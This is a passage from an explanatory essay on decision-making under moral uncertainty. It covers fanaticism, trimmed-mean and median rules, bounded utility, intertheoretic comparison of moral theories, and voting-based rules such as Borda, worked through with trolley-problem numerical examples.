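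Ross suggested that Doug could either accept the conclusion and tell the truth or give absolutist theories at most an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both options. They think it would be overconfident to be practically certain that absolutist views are wrong, since Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, held such views.

They suggest that Doug should also be uncertain about how the two theories' scales compare. He has been assuming that saving a life has the same value in both theories. If instead a lie is equally bad in both, saving lives has only infinitesimal importance in absolutism by comparison. In their illustration, utilitarianism then favours the lie by 99 units and absolutism opposes it by 1. Doug should lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism on this second scale is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

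This helps Doug, but uncertainty about scales can also create fanaticism. As Baker notes, MacAskill and colleagues' own account of scales implies that every theory has amplified versions, with the same verdicts but larger stakes. Suppose the trolley agent gives a credence of 0.001 to its ordinary deontological theory with every score multiplied by 10,000. The average scores are then −42.2 for Push, −11.6 for Switch and −6.0 for Nothing, so the agent does nothing and lets the trolley hit ten people.

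### Medians and trimmed means

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define fanaticism formally. We start with any set of theories and any set of actions, and add some new theories, scaling down the old credences to make room. The new theories are dominant if two conditions hold:

- The rule ranks the actions in the same way using all the theories as it does using the new ones alone.
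- Using the old theories alone, it would rank the actions differently.

A rule is k-fanatical, for some k between 0 and 0.5, if we can always find new dominant theories with a total credence of at most k. It is Pascalian if this is true for every k, however small.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian, meaning that a theory with very low credence can determine the ranking of actions if its scores are far enough apart. Szabo and colleagues show this by adding a theory with credence c that doesn't rank the old winner first. Its scores for successive actions are m/c apart, so they are m apart after weighting, however small c is. If m is larger than any difference between the old weighted averages, the final ranking matches the new theory's. In the original trolley case, those averages differ by at most 4.4, so a theory with a credence of 0.01 could determine the ranking if its scores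 were more than 440 apart.

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. For each action, the highest trimmed mean drops the theories that give the lowest and highest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. The highest median uses the score with no more than half the credence above it and no more than half below. They prove that the trimmed mean is k′-fanatical only when k′ is greater than k, and that the median isn't fanatical for any k.

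| Rule | Original two theories | With the railway theory |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Push | Push |
| My Favourite Option | Push | Push |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Switch | Push |
| Highest trimmed mean (k = 0.1) | Switch | Switch |
| Highest median | Push | Push |

The trimmed mean does best here because it weighs the two main theories against each other and ignores the third. But it has a sharp cut-off. At a credence of 0.1 the railway theory would have no effect on Switch's score, and at 0.11 it would lower that score by 1,100.

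The median has no cut-off like this, but it ignores stakes in the same way as My Favourite Theory. When a theory has more than half the credence, the median is always that theory's score, so the agent would push the man even at a deontological score of −400. Szabo and colleagues concede that this may be a serious drawback and lean towards moderate trimming. Their definition of non-fanaticism is also easy to satisfy, because a rule needs only one starting set that no small group of theories can take over, and their proof for the median uses a starting set with a single theory.

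If every theory ranks one option strictly above another, the median does too, because raising every score raises the middle one. But the median can tie an option with one that dominates it. For example, Switch would dominate an added option that scores (−2, −3), but both would have a median of −2 because utilitarianism scores both at −2 and has most of the credence.

The trimmed mean can even choose an option that every theory ranks below another available option. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85, and k is 0.1.

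| Option | Theory 1 (0.1) | Theory 2 (0.05) | Theory 3 (0.85) | Theory set aside | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −10.1 | 0 | Theory 2 | −1.05 |
| B | −20 | −10.2 | −0.1 | Theory 1 | −0.66 |

All three theories rank A above B, but B has the higher trimmed mean because the rule removes a different theory for each option. Removing exactly a tenth of the credence from each end, splitting a theory's credence where necessary, would fix this and stop the result from depending on how we divide up theories. A dominated option could still tie with a better one if the two differ only on scores that the rule removes.

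Neither rule ranks lotteries the way an expected-score ranking would. Suppose three equally credible theories give one option scores of 0, 0 and 9, and another option scores of 0, 9 and 0. Both options have a median of 0, but a coin flip between them has expected scores of 0, 4.5 and 4.5, and so a median of 4.5. An agent who ranks by the median would therefore prefer the coin flip to either option, which violates Independence.

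Both rules also require comparable levels, because they sort scores from different theories, whereas expected choiceworthiness requires only comparable units. Suppose three equally credible theories score A at 3, 0 and 10, and B at 0, 1 and 11. The medians are 3 and 1, so A wins. If we subtract 100 from both of the first theory's scores, which leaves an interval-scale theory unchanged, the medians become 0 and 1, and B wins. The median does not require comparable units when there is a single middle score, but the trimmed mean requires both comparable levels and comparable units.

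### Ignoring small probabilities

Fanaticism also arises without moral uncertainty. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) compares saving one life for certain with a lottery that has a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. If the possible gain is large enough, the lottery has the higher expected value, however small the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two common ways to avoid this conclusion, which are to ignore very small probabilities or to put a limit on utility.

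Any threshold for ignoring probabilities is arbitrary, and its effects depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If Tracy ignored every theory with a credence below 0.02, she would discard all 98 versions of prioritarianism and follow utilitarianism, just as she does under My Favourite Theory. Ignoring a theory can also violate dominance, because the agent becomes indifferent between two options when one is better according to the ignored theory and they are equally good according to the others.

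A further objection is that small risks add up. Someone who ignores a 0.001 chance of killing a person on each of a thousand independent occasions has about a 63 percent chance of killing at least one. This objection is weaker under moral uncertainty, because a theory is true on all thousand occasions or on none. Repeating the choice raises the total at stake but doesn't make the theory more probable.

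Baker considers a variant that ignores possibilities we know to be false, even if we give them some credence. We may know that a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for our wallet is lying. But this variant doesn't exclude the theories that cause the trouble, because we don't know that absolutism is false, or that the interests of vast future populations don't outweigh our other obligations.

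### Putting a limit on utility

The second approach converts choiceworthiness into a utility that levels off. Baker uses U(x) = 100 tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small scores and stays between −100 and 100. In Baker's example, an agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, which scores one option at 10 and another at 5. A fanatical theory scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. The second option has the higher expected choiceworthiness, about 15 against 10, but the first has the higher expected utility, 9.97 against 5.

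However, this works only if the limit is tight enough. In the trolley case with the railway theory, this function gives Push about −2.18 and Switch about −2.58, so the agent still pushes the man. If utility levels off at 50 instead of 100, Switch rises to about −2.08 and the agent chooses it. The choice between injuring one person and injuring two therefore depends on a number that neither main theory specifies.

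A limit on utility also hides real differences in stakes. In Baker's example, one theory favours the first of two options by 100,000, and another favours the second by 10,000. With a credence of 0.49 in the first theory and 0.51 in the second, the first option seems better. But under the limit both gains convert to a utility of about 100, so the agent chooses the second option.

When losses are large, the agent can choose an option that is worse according to all its theories. Suppose every theory assigns a score of −1 for each person harmed and considers nothing else, and the agent can either harm 60 people for certain or take an even chance of harming 130 or nobody. Under every theory, the first option is better, with an expected score of −60 against −65. But the agent takes the gamble, because its expected utility is about −43, while the utility of −60 is about −54.

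Some moral theories also reject any upper limit on value. Saving a third person matters no less when we have already saved two, and a theory that adds up everyone's welfare has no maximum. The Stanford Encyclopedia also gives an argument from unanimity against a limit. Suppose we can either benefit one randomly chosen person out of n or take a 1/n chance of giving all n a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get more from the second option, so the second seems better. Since n can be as large as we like, we would then give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

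There are also strong arguments against fanaticism. A fanatical agent must prefer some gambles to every one of their possible outcomes. It can then make a series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off, or give up something of value to avoid information.

### Is fanaticism special to moral uncertainty?

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism is a general problem in decision theory, and that the best solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks fanaticism shows that the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated differently. It is less useful to a designer who has to choose a rule now, because MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

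Baker doubts that a solution would carry over so easily, because an agent that takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be uncertain whether a limit on utility is appropriate. In Baker's example, the agent must weigh a rule with a limit, which scores the options at 9.97 and 5, against a rule without one, which scores them at 10 and 15. As the fanatical theory's stakes grow, so does the gap between the options' scores under the rule without a limit, and fanaticism could therefore return in the choice between rules. Baker allows that the agent could avoid this if the correct decision theory applied whatever the agent believed about decision theory, much as externalists say of morality.

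Amplified theories are also harder to dismiss than far-fetched factual claims. We have evidence that strangers who promise astronomical rewards are lying, but an amplified theory agrees with the original about every case, so no example counts against one more than the other. A designer could require credence to fall much faster than the stakes rise. If a version with k times the stakes had a credence proportional to 1/k³, its effect on the average would be proportional to 1/k², and the effects for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would have a finite sum. This would limit the influence of amplified theories, but the designer would be choosing the credences to get an acceptable answer.

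## Can theories with different scales be compared at all?

Maximising expected choiceworthiness favoured Switch in the double trolley case, assuming that one deontological unit counts as much as one person harmed. If it counts as much as k people harmed, the deontological row becomes −4k, −k, 0, and the choice depends on k with credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | Best when |
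|---|---|---|
| Push | −0.6 − 1.6k | k is below 0.5 |
| Switch | −1.2 − 0.4k | k is between 0.5 and 12 |
| Nothing | −6 | k is above 12 |

Whoever sets k therefore chooses the policy. Designers could set k by a statistical rule that gives each theory equal influence, but the rule wouldn't show whether more is at stake under one theory than under the other.

Some theories seem easy to compare. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient animals. The two differ only about animals, so saving a human life seems to matter equally on both. People also readily understand the claim that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination, even though it compares how wrong the same act is under two moral views.

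### Common ground between theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who is unsure whether to maximise total welfare or a weighted sum of welfare and beauty. We could also describe this agent as certain that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does, which suggests that a unit of welfare is worth the same under both theories. Suppose that a unit of beauty, if it matters, is worth two units of welfare, and that saving a garden would preserve five units of beauty but lose four units of welfare. Saving the garden is worse by 4 if only welfare matters and better by 6 if beauty matters too. The agent should save it if its credence in the theory that includes beauty is above 0.4.

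This method is harder to extend to theories with less in common. In 2009, Andrew Sepielli proposed looking for three options that two theories rank in the same order, with the gaps between them in the same proportion, and treating each gap as the same size in both theories. He gives up this proposal in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* because different sets of options can produce different exchange rates between the theories.

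MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing utilitarianism with a version of prioritarianism that scores a life by the square root of its length in years. Both theories imply that a second rescue is worth as much as the first. If the people in danger are 16 years old and would live another nine years, each rescue is worth 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit. If they are 64, each rescue is still worth 9 utilitarian units but only about 0.54 prioritarian units. A prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if we match the theories on the 16-year-olds, and about 16.5 if we match them on the 64-year-olds.

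The same thing happens in the trolley case. Both theories assign a score of 0 when nobody is harmed. If we assume that throwing the switch and hitting two people is equally bad under both theories, then −2 on the utilitarian scale equals −1 on the deontological scale, so k is 2 and the agent throws the switch. If we assume instead that pushing the man is equally bad under both, then −1 on the utilitarian scale equals −4 on the deontological scale, so k is 0.25 and the agent pushes the man.

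Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, looks for common ground in the content of theories, including the claims that explain their scores. If two theories both value beauty, for example, an agent should assume by default that the reasons to promote beauty are equally strong on each. MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent with credence in three theories:

- Pleasure and knowledge have value, and a unit of each counts equally.
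- Knowledge and beauty have value, and a unit of each counts equally.
- Beauty and pleasure have value, and a unit of beauty counts as much as two units of pleasure.

If each value has the same weight wherever it appears, a unit of pleasure must be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that equal weight is only a default, and that an agent whose theories conflict in this way should have some belief that explains why pleasure matters more on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes agents need beliefs about how theories compare, which the sceptic denies.

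A third theory can sometimes connect two that have nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but knows how he would weigh them if both did. That trade-off gives him an exchange rate between the pleasure-only and achievement-only theories. In the trolley case, a mixed theory that counts both the total harm and the agent's own part in it could provide the link. But an agent who finds one such theory credible will probably find several credible, each with a different k.

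### A scale that all theories share

MacAskill and colleagues treat choiceworthiness as a real quantity, like mass. Two physical theories can assign different masses to the same object, and we can ask which assigns more because both describe the same quantity. On one view in metaphysics, each object has its mass independently of other objects, and facts about which objects are heavier follow from those masses. There could then be a world exactly like ours except that everything in it is twice as massive. If options likewise have degrees of choiceworthiness independently of other options, a moral theory is an attempt to state those degrees, and k has a correct value even if nobody knows it.

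This approach can cover theories that have no values in common. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that numerical scores may only be a convenient way to represent how a theory ranks risky prospects, and may not measure any further quantity. The analogy with mass is also weak where designers most need help, because physicists with rival theories can put the same object on the same balance, but no instrument measures how wrong it is to push someone. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account explains what would make a comparison true but not how to find out which ones are true. For that, they recommend the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments.

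Jennifer Carr's 2020 proposal avoids comparing theories. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains, the agent assigns probabilities directly to how choiceworthy each option really is, then takes the average. In the trolley case, it might give a probability of 0.6 to Push being better than Switch by 1 and 0.4 to Push being worse by 3. But if the agent is unsure between utilitarianism and deontology, it still has to choose k to decide whether the second gap is 3 or 30.

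### Theories that differ only in what is at stake

If theories share a scale, each has amplified versions, which give the same verdicts with more at stake. It is puzzling how a theory and its amplified version could be distinct, since someone certain of one would act exactly like someone certain of the other.

MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of Sophie, who at first believes that everyone's welfare matters but that her family and friends matter more. Suppose she counts a friend's welfare at 5 and a stranger's at 1, and then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. She might decide that special relationships add no value, so that everyone counts at 1. Disappointment would then be fitting, because her friends matter less than she thought. Or she might decide that she has such a relationship with all of humanity, so that everyone counts at 5. It would then be more fitting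 to feel a new connection with strangers.

The difference also affects what she should do when she is uncertain. Suppose a lie would help three strangers by 1 unit each, and she has a credence of 0.2 in her new view and 0.8 in a theory that counts the lie as a loss of 1 unit. If the new view counts everyone at 1, the expected gain from lying is 0.6 and the expected loss is 0.8, so she should tell the truth. If it counts everyone at 5, the expected gain is 3, so she should lie.

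The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what evidence could favour one version over another. MacAskill and colleagues think it depends on why Sophie changed her mind. If she wanted a simpler theory, she should give more credence to the version in which everyone counts at 1. If it struck her as arbitrary which people she is close to, she should favour the version in which everyone counts at 5. This is a good answer for Sophie because she is revising a view whose stakes she already knew. But an agent who encounters deontology and utilitarianism as two finished theories has no earlier view to compare them with.

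MacAskill and colleagues would have such an agent divide its credence among the possible versions. But the result can depend on which theory's scale the agent treats as fixed. Suppose it thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. If it keeps the utilitarian scores fixed and multiplies the deontological ones, the average multiplier is 5.05 and it should choose Switch. If it keeps the deontological scores fixed, it multiplies the utilitarian ones by 10 or 0.1. The average multiplier is again 5.05, but it now applies to the utilitarian scores, so the agent should choose Push. The agent therefore needs to know whether it is unsure about the utilitarian stakes or the deontological ones, and few people could say which they are unsure about.

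### Exchange rates from the agent's own judgements

On Riedener's view, by contrast, the agent's considered judgements about what it ought to do in various uncertain cases determine how the theories compare. Riedener calls this view constructivism because the comparisons are a product of reasonable deliberation and do not exist independently of it.

For example, the agent might judge that it should push the man instead of throwing the switch only when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.9. At 0.9, Push scores −0.9 − 0.4k and Switch scores −1.8 − 0.1k, which are equal when k is 3. This value also implies that the agent should do nothing only when its credence in utilitarianism is below 3/11, or about 0.27. If that seems wrong, the agent has to revise one of its judgements.

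MacAskill and colleagues object that constructivism gets the explanation backwards. Kate has a credence of 0.8 in ordinary views about spending money and 0.2 in Singer's view that she must give much of it to the poor. It seems she should give, but only because we already think much more is at stake if Singer is right. This is a strong objection to constructivism as an account of what makes comparisons true. It matters less to designers, who can use judgements about cases as evidence for k regardless of what makes a value of k correct. A bigger problem for designers is that careful people may arrive at different values of k, and constructivism gives no reason to think any of them is mistaken.

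### The argument that comparison is impossible

Gracely thought that ethical frameworks differ too deeply for such comparisons. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues for a similar conclusion in more detail:

1. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, an agent needs a numerical scale for each theory and a way to match their units.
2. A theory's ranking of outcomes and gambles leaves the unit of its scale open.
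3. Nothing else in the theories determines how their units match.
4. Any match that we stipulate will be arbitrary and have implausible results.
5. So the rule can't tell a morally uncertain agent what to do, unless we begin with many judgements about what such agents ought to do.

Hedden's main example is an agent who is unsure whether utilitarianism should maximise total or average happiness. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness equals a unit of average happiness, the agent should adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999 percent confident in the average view. We could instead multiply the average view's scores by 6 billion, so that both theories give equal value to a small gain for everyone now alive. With equal credences and the same fall in average happiness, the agent should then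 adopt the policy only if it raises the population above 18 billion. Hedden objects that any such threshold is arbitrary.

In reply to premise 4, MacAskill and colleagues argue that a theory with more at stake should have more influence. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have outweighed every other consideration in an expected-value calculation, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad than it seemed. The reply shows that lopsided results don't refute a comparison, but not that a threshold of 18 billion is any better than one of 10 billion or 100 billion.

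Sepielli challenges premise 3 with the example of a student who learns about factory farming and comes to suspect that it is as bad as extreme cruelty to humans. The student now thinks that factory farming may be terrible. It would be odd to conclude instead that cruelty to humans may be only a minor wrong, although both conclusions make the two practices equally bad. Sepielli therefore argues that a comparison between the two views is part of what the student has in mind when considering them.

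So premise 3 is false for views that differ on a single issue, as the student's do. The premise is much more plausible for the trolley agent's theories, since few people who are torn between utilitarianism and deontology have a particular exchange rate in mind. Hedden's argument is therefore a problem for only some pairs of theories, and an agent can still maximise expected choiceworthiness across the theories it can compare.

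### Do moral beliefs bear on what one ought to do?

For externalists such as Weatherson and Harman, exchange rates are irrelevant, because what people ought to do doesn't depend on their moral beliefs. Weatherson also argues that caring about rightness in general is fetishistic. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares both about acting rightly and about the things that make acts right, such as other people's welfare. They add that Weatherson sees nothing fetishistic in avoiding an act because it might be cowardly. Someone unsure whether an act is cowardly or prudent is also morally uncertain, and can weigh the possibilities without thinking about rightness in general.

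Harman worries about treating moral ignorance as an excuse. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone, and they excuse only people who have done their best to find out what is right. Sepielli responds by replacing the agent's own confidence with the probability that the agent's moral view deserves, so being certain doesn't help a fanatic.

Podgorski argues against externalism in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*. In Podgorski's example, Heloise divides her credence equally between two theories of value. She has a box that contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip.

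| If she opens the box and releases | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| An azzip | 1 | −2 |
| A buzzip | −2 | 1 |

An angel who knows which theory is true, and never lies, tells her that opening the box will be good. She can infer that the box holds an azzip if theory A is true and a buzzip if theory B is true. Clearly she should open it. If a truthful devil instead tells her that opening the box will be bad, she should clearly leave it closed.

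An externalist can't reach both answers. Heloise has the same factual beliefs in both cases: she thinks the box is equally likely to hold an azzip or a buzzip. If theory A is true, opening the box has an expected value of ½(1) + ½(−2) = −0.5 in each case, so she should refuse the angel's gift as well as the devil's.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness makes the same mistake if it uses one set of factual probabilities for every theory. To fix this, Podgorski calculates each theory's score with the probabilities the agent would have if that theory were true. Opening the angel's box then scores 1, and opening the devil's box scores −2. Planners would need to calculate the values Vᵢ(π) this way whenever an agent's moral and factual beliefs are linked, for instance when the agent predicts the behaviour of someone it trusts to do the right thing.

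Externalists could reply that Heloise shouldn't be guided by beliefs about goodness at all. They often cite Huckleberry Finn, who seems to deserve praise for helping his friend Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that helping him is wrong. Podgorski accepts that compassion can be a better guide than a mistaken moral belief, but points out that this doesn't make moral beliefs irrelevant. If they were irrelevant, it would be hard to see why anyone should think about moral questions before acting.

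### Uncertainty about the rules themselves

Weatherson also argues that taking moral uncertainty into account leads to a regress:

1. If agents should take account of their uncertainty about morality, they should also take account of their uncertainty about how to do so.
2. They can be uncertain about every rule for handling uncertainty, at every level.
3. So either no rule ever settles what to do, or some rule applies whatever the agent believes about it.
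4. If a rule can apply regardless of what the agent believes, moral principles could apply in that way from the start.

MacAskill and colleagues reject premise 2 as a description of real people. Someone may be able to doubt a rule at any given level, but it doesn't follow that anyone can doubt the rules at all levels at once. They suggest acting on the lowest-level rule that the agent isn't uncertain about. They accept that some rule has to apply regardless of belief, but this doesn't make externalism equally good, because a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true can't use the true one as a guide.

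Sepielli points out that uncertainty about facts leads to the same regress. Most people think we should spend a million dollars to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, but they may be unsure whether expected value or a more cautious rule explains why. Externalists who take factual uncertainty into account therefore also need an answer to the regress. Sepielli also argues that an agent never faces conflicts between levels as a dilemma. An agent that is certain of a rule at one level can follow it, and otherwise has to look to the next level.

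An agent may also become sure of an option without being sure of a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that the recommendations of competing rules converge at higher levels under moderately strong assumptions. As a simplified example with k = 1, suppose the agent is unsure whether to give utilitarianism and deontology weights of 0.8 and 0.2 or equal weights.

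| Weights | Push | Switch | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | −1.6 | −1.8 | Push, by 0.2 |
| Equal | −2.5 | −1.5 | Switch, by 1 |

The agent is also unsure how to weigh these two rows, and considers the same two sets of weights. Switch wins by 0.04 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and by 0.4 with equal weights. Both methods now recommend Switch, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. But the calculation requires scores on a common scale, so an agent that doesn't know k can't use it. Sepielli notes that even when the rules don't fully converge, they may agree in excluding some options.

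### What a rough comparison can settle

An agent may be able to say that k lies within a certain range, but not where. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* represents this imprecision with a set of scales instead of a single one. On this view, k has no exact value to be uncertain about, just as Chile, which stretches from 17 to 56 degrees south, has no single latitude.

A range can remove policies from the Pareto set. In the version of the trolley case where the emergency brake works half the time, four policies are undominated.

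| Policy | Value vector | Expected choiceworthiness | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull brake, then Push if it fails | (−0.5, −3) | −0.3 − 1.2k | k is below 0.5 |
| Pull brake, then Switch if it fails | (−1, −1.5) | −0.6 − 0.6k | k is between 0.5 and 3 |
| Leave brake, then Switch | (−2, −1) | −1.2 − 0.4k | k is between 3 and 12 |
| Leave brake, then Nothing | (−10, 0) | −6 | k is above 12 |

Matching the two theories on the switch gave k = 2, and matching them on the push gave k = 0.25. Suppose the agent can't decide between these matches and accepts every value from 0.25 to 2. For every k in this range, pulling the brake and then throwing the switch is better than either policy that leaves the brake alone, so the agent should pull the brake. If the brake fails, the range doesn't determine whether the agent should push the man or throw the switch.

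This result depends on the agent's credences as well as the range. If its credence in utilitarianism were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the policy of leaving the brake and throwing the switch would be best when k is 2, and would stay in the set.

The agent also needs a rule for using the range. Hare's prospectism would rule out any policy that isn't best at some value of k, including policies in a dent, such as the replacement for Switch that scores (−2, −3.8). A more cautious rule would rule out a policy only if some other policy is better at every value of k. If k could be anything from 2 to 10, this rule would keep the replacement, because Push is better when k is 2 and Nothing is better when k is 10, but neither is better across the whole range.

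Even a wide range for k can protect the agent from some sure losses, such as the one it suffers by pushing the man in one trolley case and doing nothing in the next. If k is certainly below 12, Switch is always better than Nothing, so the agent can't make that mistake.

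## What can be done using only each theory's ranking?

An agent that has no idea what k is still knows how each theory ranks the options. Some theories may offer only a ranking. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as ranking murder below lying, and lying below failing to help someone in need, but they don't think it makes sense to ask which gap is bigger. James Hudson thought that an agent couldn't hedge between theories whose units it can't compare. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an election can be decided using only voters' rankings.

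In their analogy, each theory is a voter, its ranking is a ballot, and the agent's credence in it is its share of the vote. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) also lists moral uncertainty as a use for purely ordinal methods, and treats such single-person problems as questions of rational choice, not political fairness.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

My Favourite Option has already run into the oldest problem with voting, when three equally credible theories led the agent in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Applied to a finite number of theories and at least three options, Arrow's theorem implies that no rule for combining rankings meets all five of these conditions:

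- Unrestricted Domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social Ordering: the result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every theory ranks x strictly above y, so does the result.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is no theory whose strict preferences the result always follows, however the other theories rank the options.
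- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the result's ranking of x against y depends only on how each theory ranks x against y.

One proof works by finding smaller and smaller decisive groups of theories. A group is decisive if the overall ranking must put one option above another whenever every theory in the group does. By Weak Pareto, the group of all theories is decisive. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. The first part ranks the options x, y, z, the second ranks them y, z, x, and every theory outside the group ranks them z, x, y. Both parts put y above z, so the overall ranking does too. If it also puts x above z, it agrees with the first part against all the other theories. If it doesn't, it must put y above x, which agrees with the second part against all the others. Independence and Weak Pareto then make that part decisive in every case. So any decisive group of two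 or more theories contains a smaller one, and repeating the argument leads to a single decisive theory, a dictator.

Unequal credences don't help, because the theorem never assumes that voters count equally.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that interval scales don't help either, unless theories are comparable. Suppose each theory supplies scores Vᵢ, but the result must stay the same if we replace them with aᵢVᵢ + bᵢ, choosing any positive aᵢ and any bᵢ separately for each theory. When the rule compares x with y, Independence lets it use only two scores from each theory. By changing the unit and the zero, we can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. For example, −1 and −10 can become 1 and 0, and so can −1 and −2. The two scores therefore carry no information beyond their order, and Arrow's theorem applies again. To use more than the order, designers must either assume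 some comparability or give up Independence by letting the other available options help set the scale, as variance normalisation does.

Every practical rule that uses only rankings gives up something:

| Rule | How it ranks options | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | As the most credible theory does | Non-Dictatorship |
| Pairwise majority | x above y if more credence favours x | Social Ordering |
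| Dominance | x above y if x dominates y | Social Ordering, since many pairs stay unranked |
| My Favourite Option | By the credence that puts each option first | Independence, and Weak Pareto below first place |
| Simpson–Kramer | By the size of each option's worst pairwise defeat | Independence, and Weak Pareto below first place |
| Borda | By the average number of options ranked lower | Independence |

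A planner that stops at the Pareto set thus satisfies every condition except Social Ordering, which requires a complete ranking. In the double trolley case, pairwise majority satisfies Social Ordering, but only by becoming a dictatorship, since utilitarianism has 0.6 of the vote and wins every comparison.

### The case for the Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues would give up Independence. Under their version of the Borda rule, an option gets one point from a theory for each option ranked below it and loses one for each option ranked above it. The agent multiplies each theory's points by its credence in that theory and adds up the results. When there are no ties, counting only the options below gives the same order.

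In one example, Julia is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She has a credence of 0.35 in a theory that ranks her options, from best to worst, as guilty, retrial, innocent. She has a credence of 0.34 in one that ranks them retrial, innocent, guilty, and 0.31 in one that ranks them innocent, retrial, guilty. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict, although theories with 0.65 of her credence rank that last. All three theories rank a retrial first or second, and it has the highest Borda score, at 1.34, compared with 0.96 for innocent and 0.70 for guilty.

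The retrial also wins under pairwise voting, because it beats each of the other verdicts. Methods that always choose such an option when there is one are called Condorcet extensions, and the Simpson–Kramer method is a simple example. MacAskill and colleagues describe Condorcet extensions as the gold standard in voting theory, but reject them all because of what can happen when an agent changes its mind.

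In their example, Jane is a commander taking aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), or go in with her soldiers moderately armed (C) or heavily armed (D). She then hears new arguments for the last of her five moral views.

| Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
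| 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

The Simpson–Kramer method first selects D, whose worst defeat is by 4/16. After Jane's credences change, it selects B, whose worst defeat is by only 2/20, even though the view she now finds more credible ranks B below D. This violates what MacAskill and colleagues call Updating Consistency, the principle that more credence in a theory should never make the result worse by that theory's standard. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet extension can fail a corresponding test for elections. Under the Borda rule, Jane's choice moves from A to D, which is an improvement according to the view she now finds more credible.

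Other scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, also pass this test. To single out the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues add Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. With equal credences in the double trolley case, Push, Switch and Nothing would tie. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that anyone who prefers the middle option here is showing an ordinal kind of risk aversion, which they don't accept as a default.

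But an agent can prefer Switch without being risk-averse. If k is 1, Switch has the highest average at equal credences, because it is near the top of both scales. Cancellation is reasonable if the theories' gaps have no size, but not if the agent just doesn't know the sizes.

### Why it misses the compromise

With the original credences, the Borda rule gives Push 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, Switch 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and Nothing 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent pushes the man. If p is its credence in utilitarianism, the three scores are 2p, 1 and 2(1 − p), so Switch ties for first place when p is one half but never wins outright. Moving from Push to Switch loses 1 on the utilitarian scale and gains 3 on the deontological one, but the Borda rule counts each change as one step.

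Restoring the dominated option of consulting a supervisor first, which scores (−3, −1.5), adds a place to both rankings. The Borda scores become 1.8 for Push, 2.0 for Switch, 1.0 for consulting and 1.2 for Nothing. The agent now throws the switch, and this change is possible because the Borda rule gives up Independence.

Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, argues that such sensitivity is plausible only if Borda scores are an imperfect proxy for hidden information about the sizes of gaps. This case fits that account well, because the extra option happens to fall in the large gap between Switch and Nothing on one scale and in the large gap between Switch and Push on the other. If the theories were truly ordinal, there would be no gap sizes for the scores to reflect.

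### Clones and the size of an option

The result can also depend on how finely we describe the options. In MacAskill and colleagues' hiring case, Jason must hire a single mother (A), a well-qualified graduate (B) or a young man from a poor background (C). He has a credence of 0.3 in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 0.3 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.4 in one that ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the Borda rule selects C, with 1.1 points against 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B.

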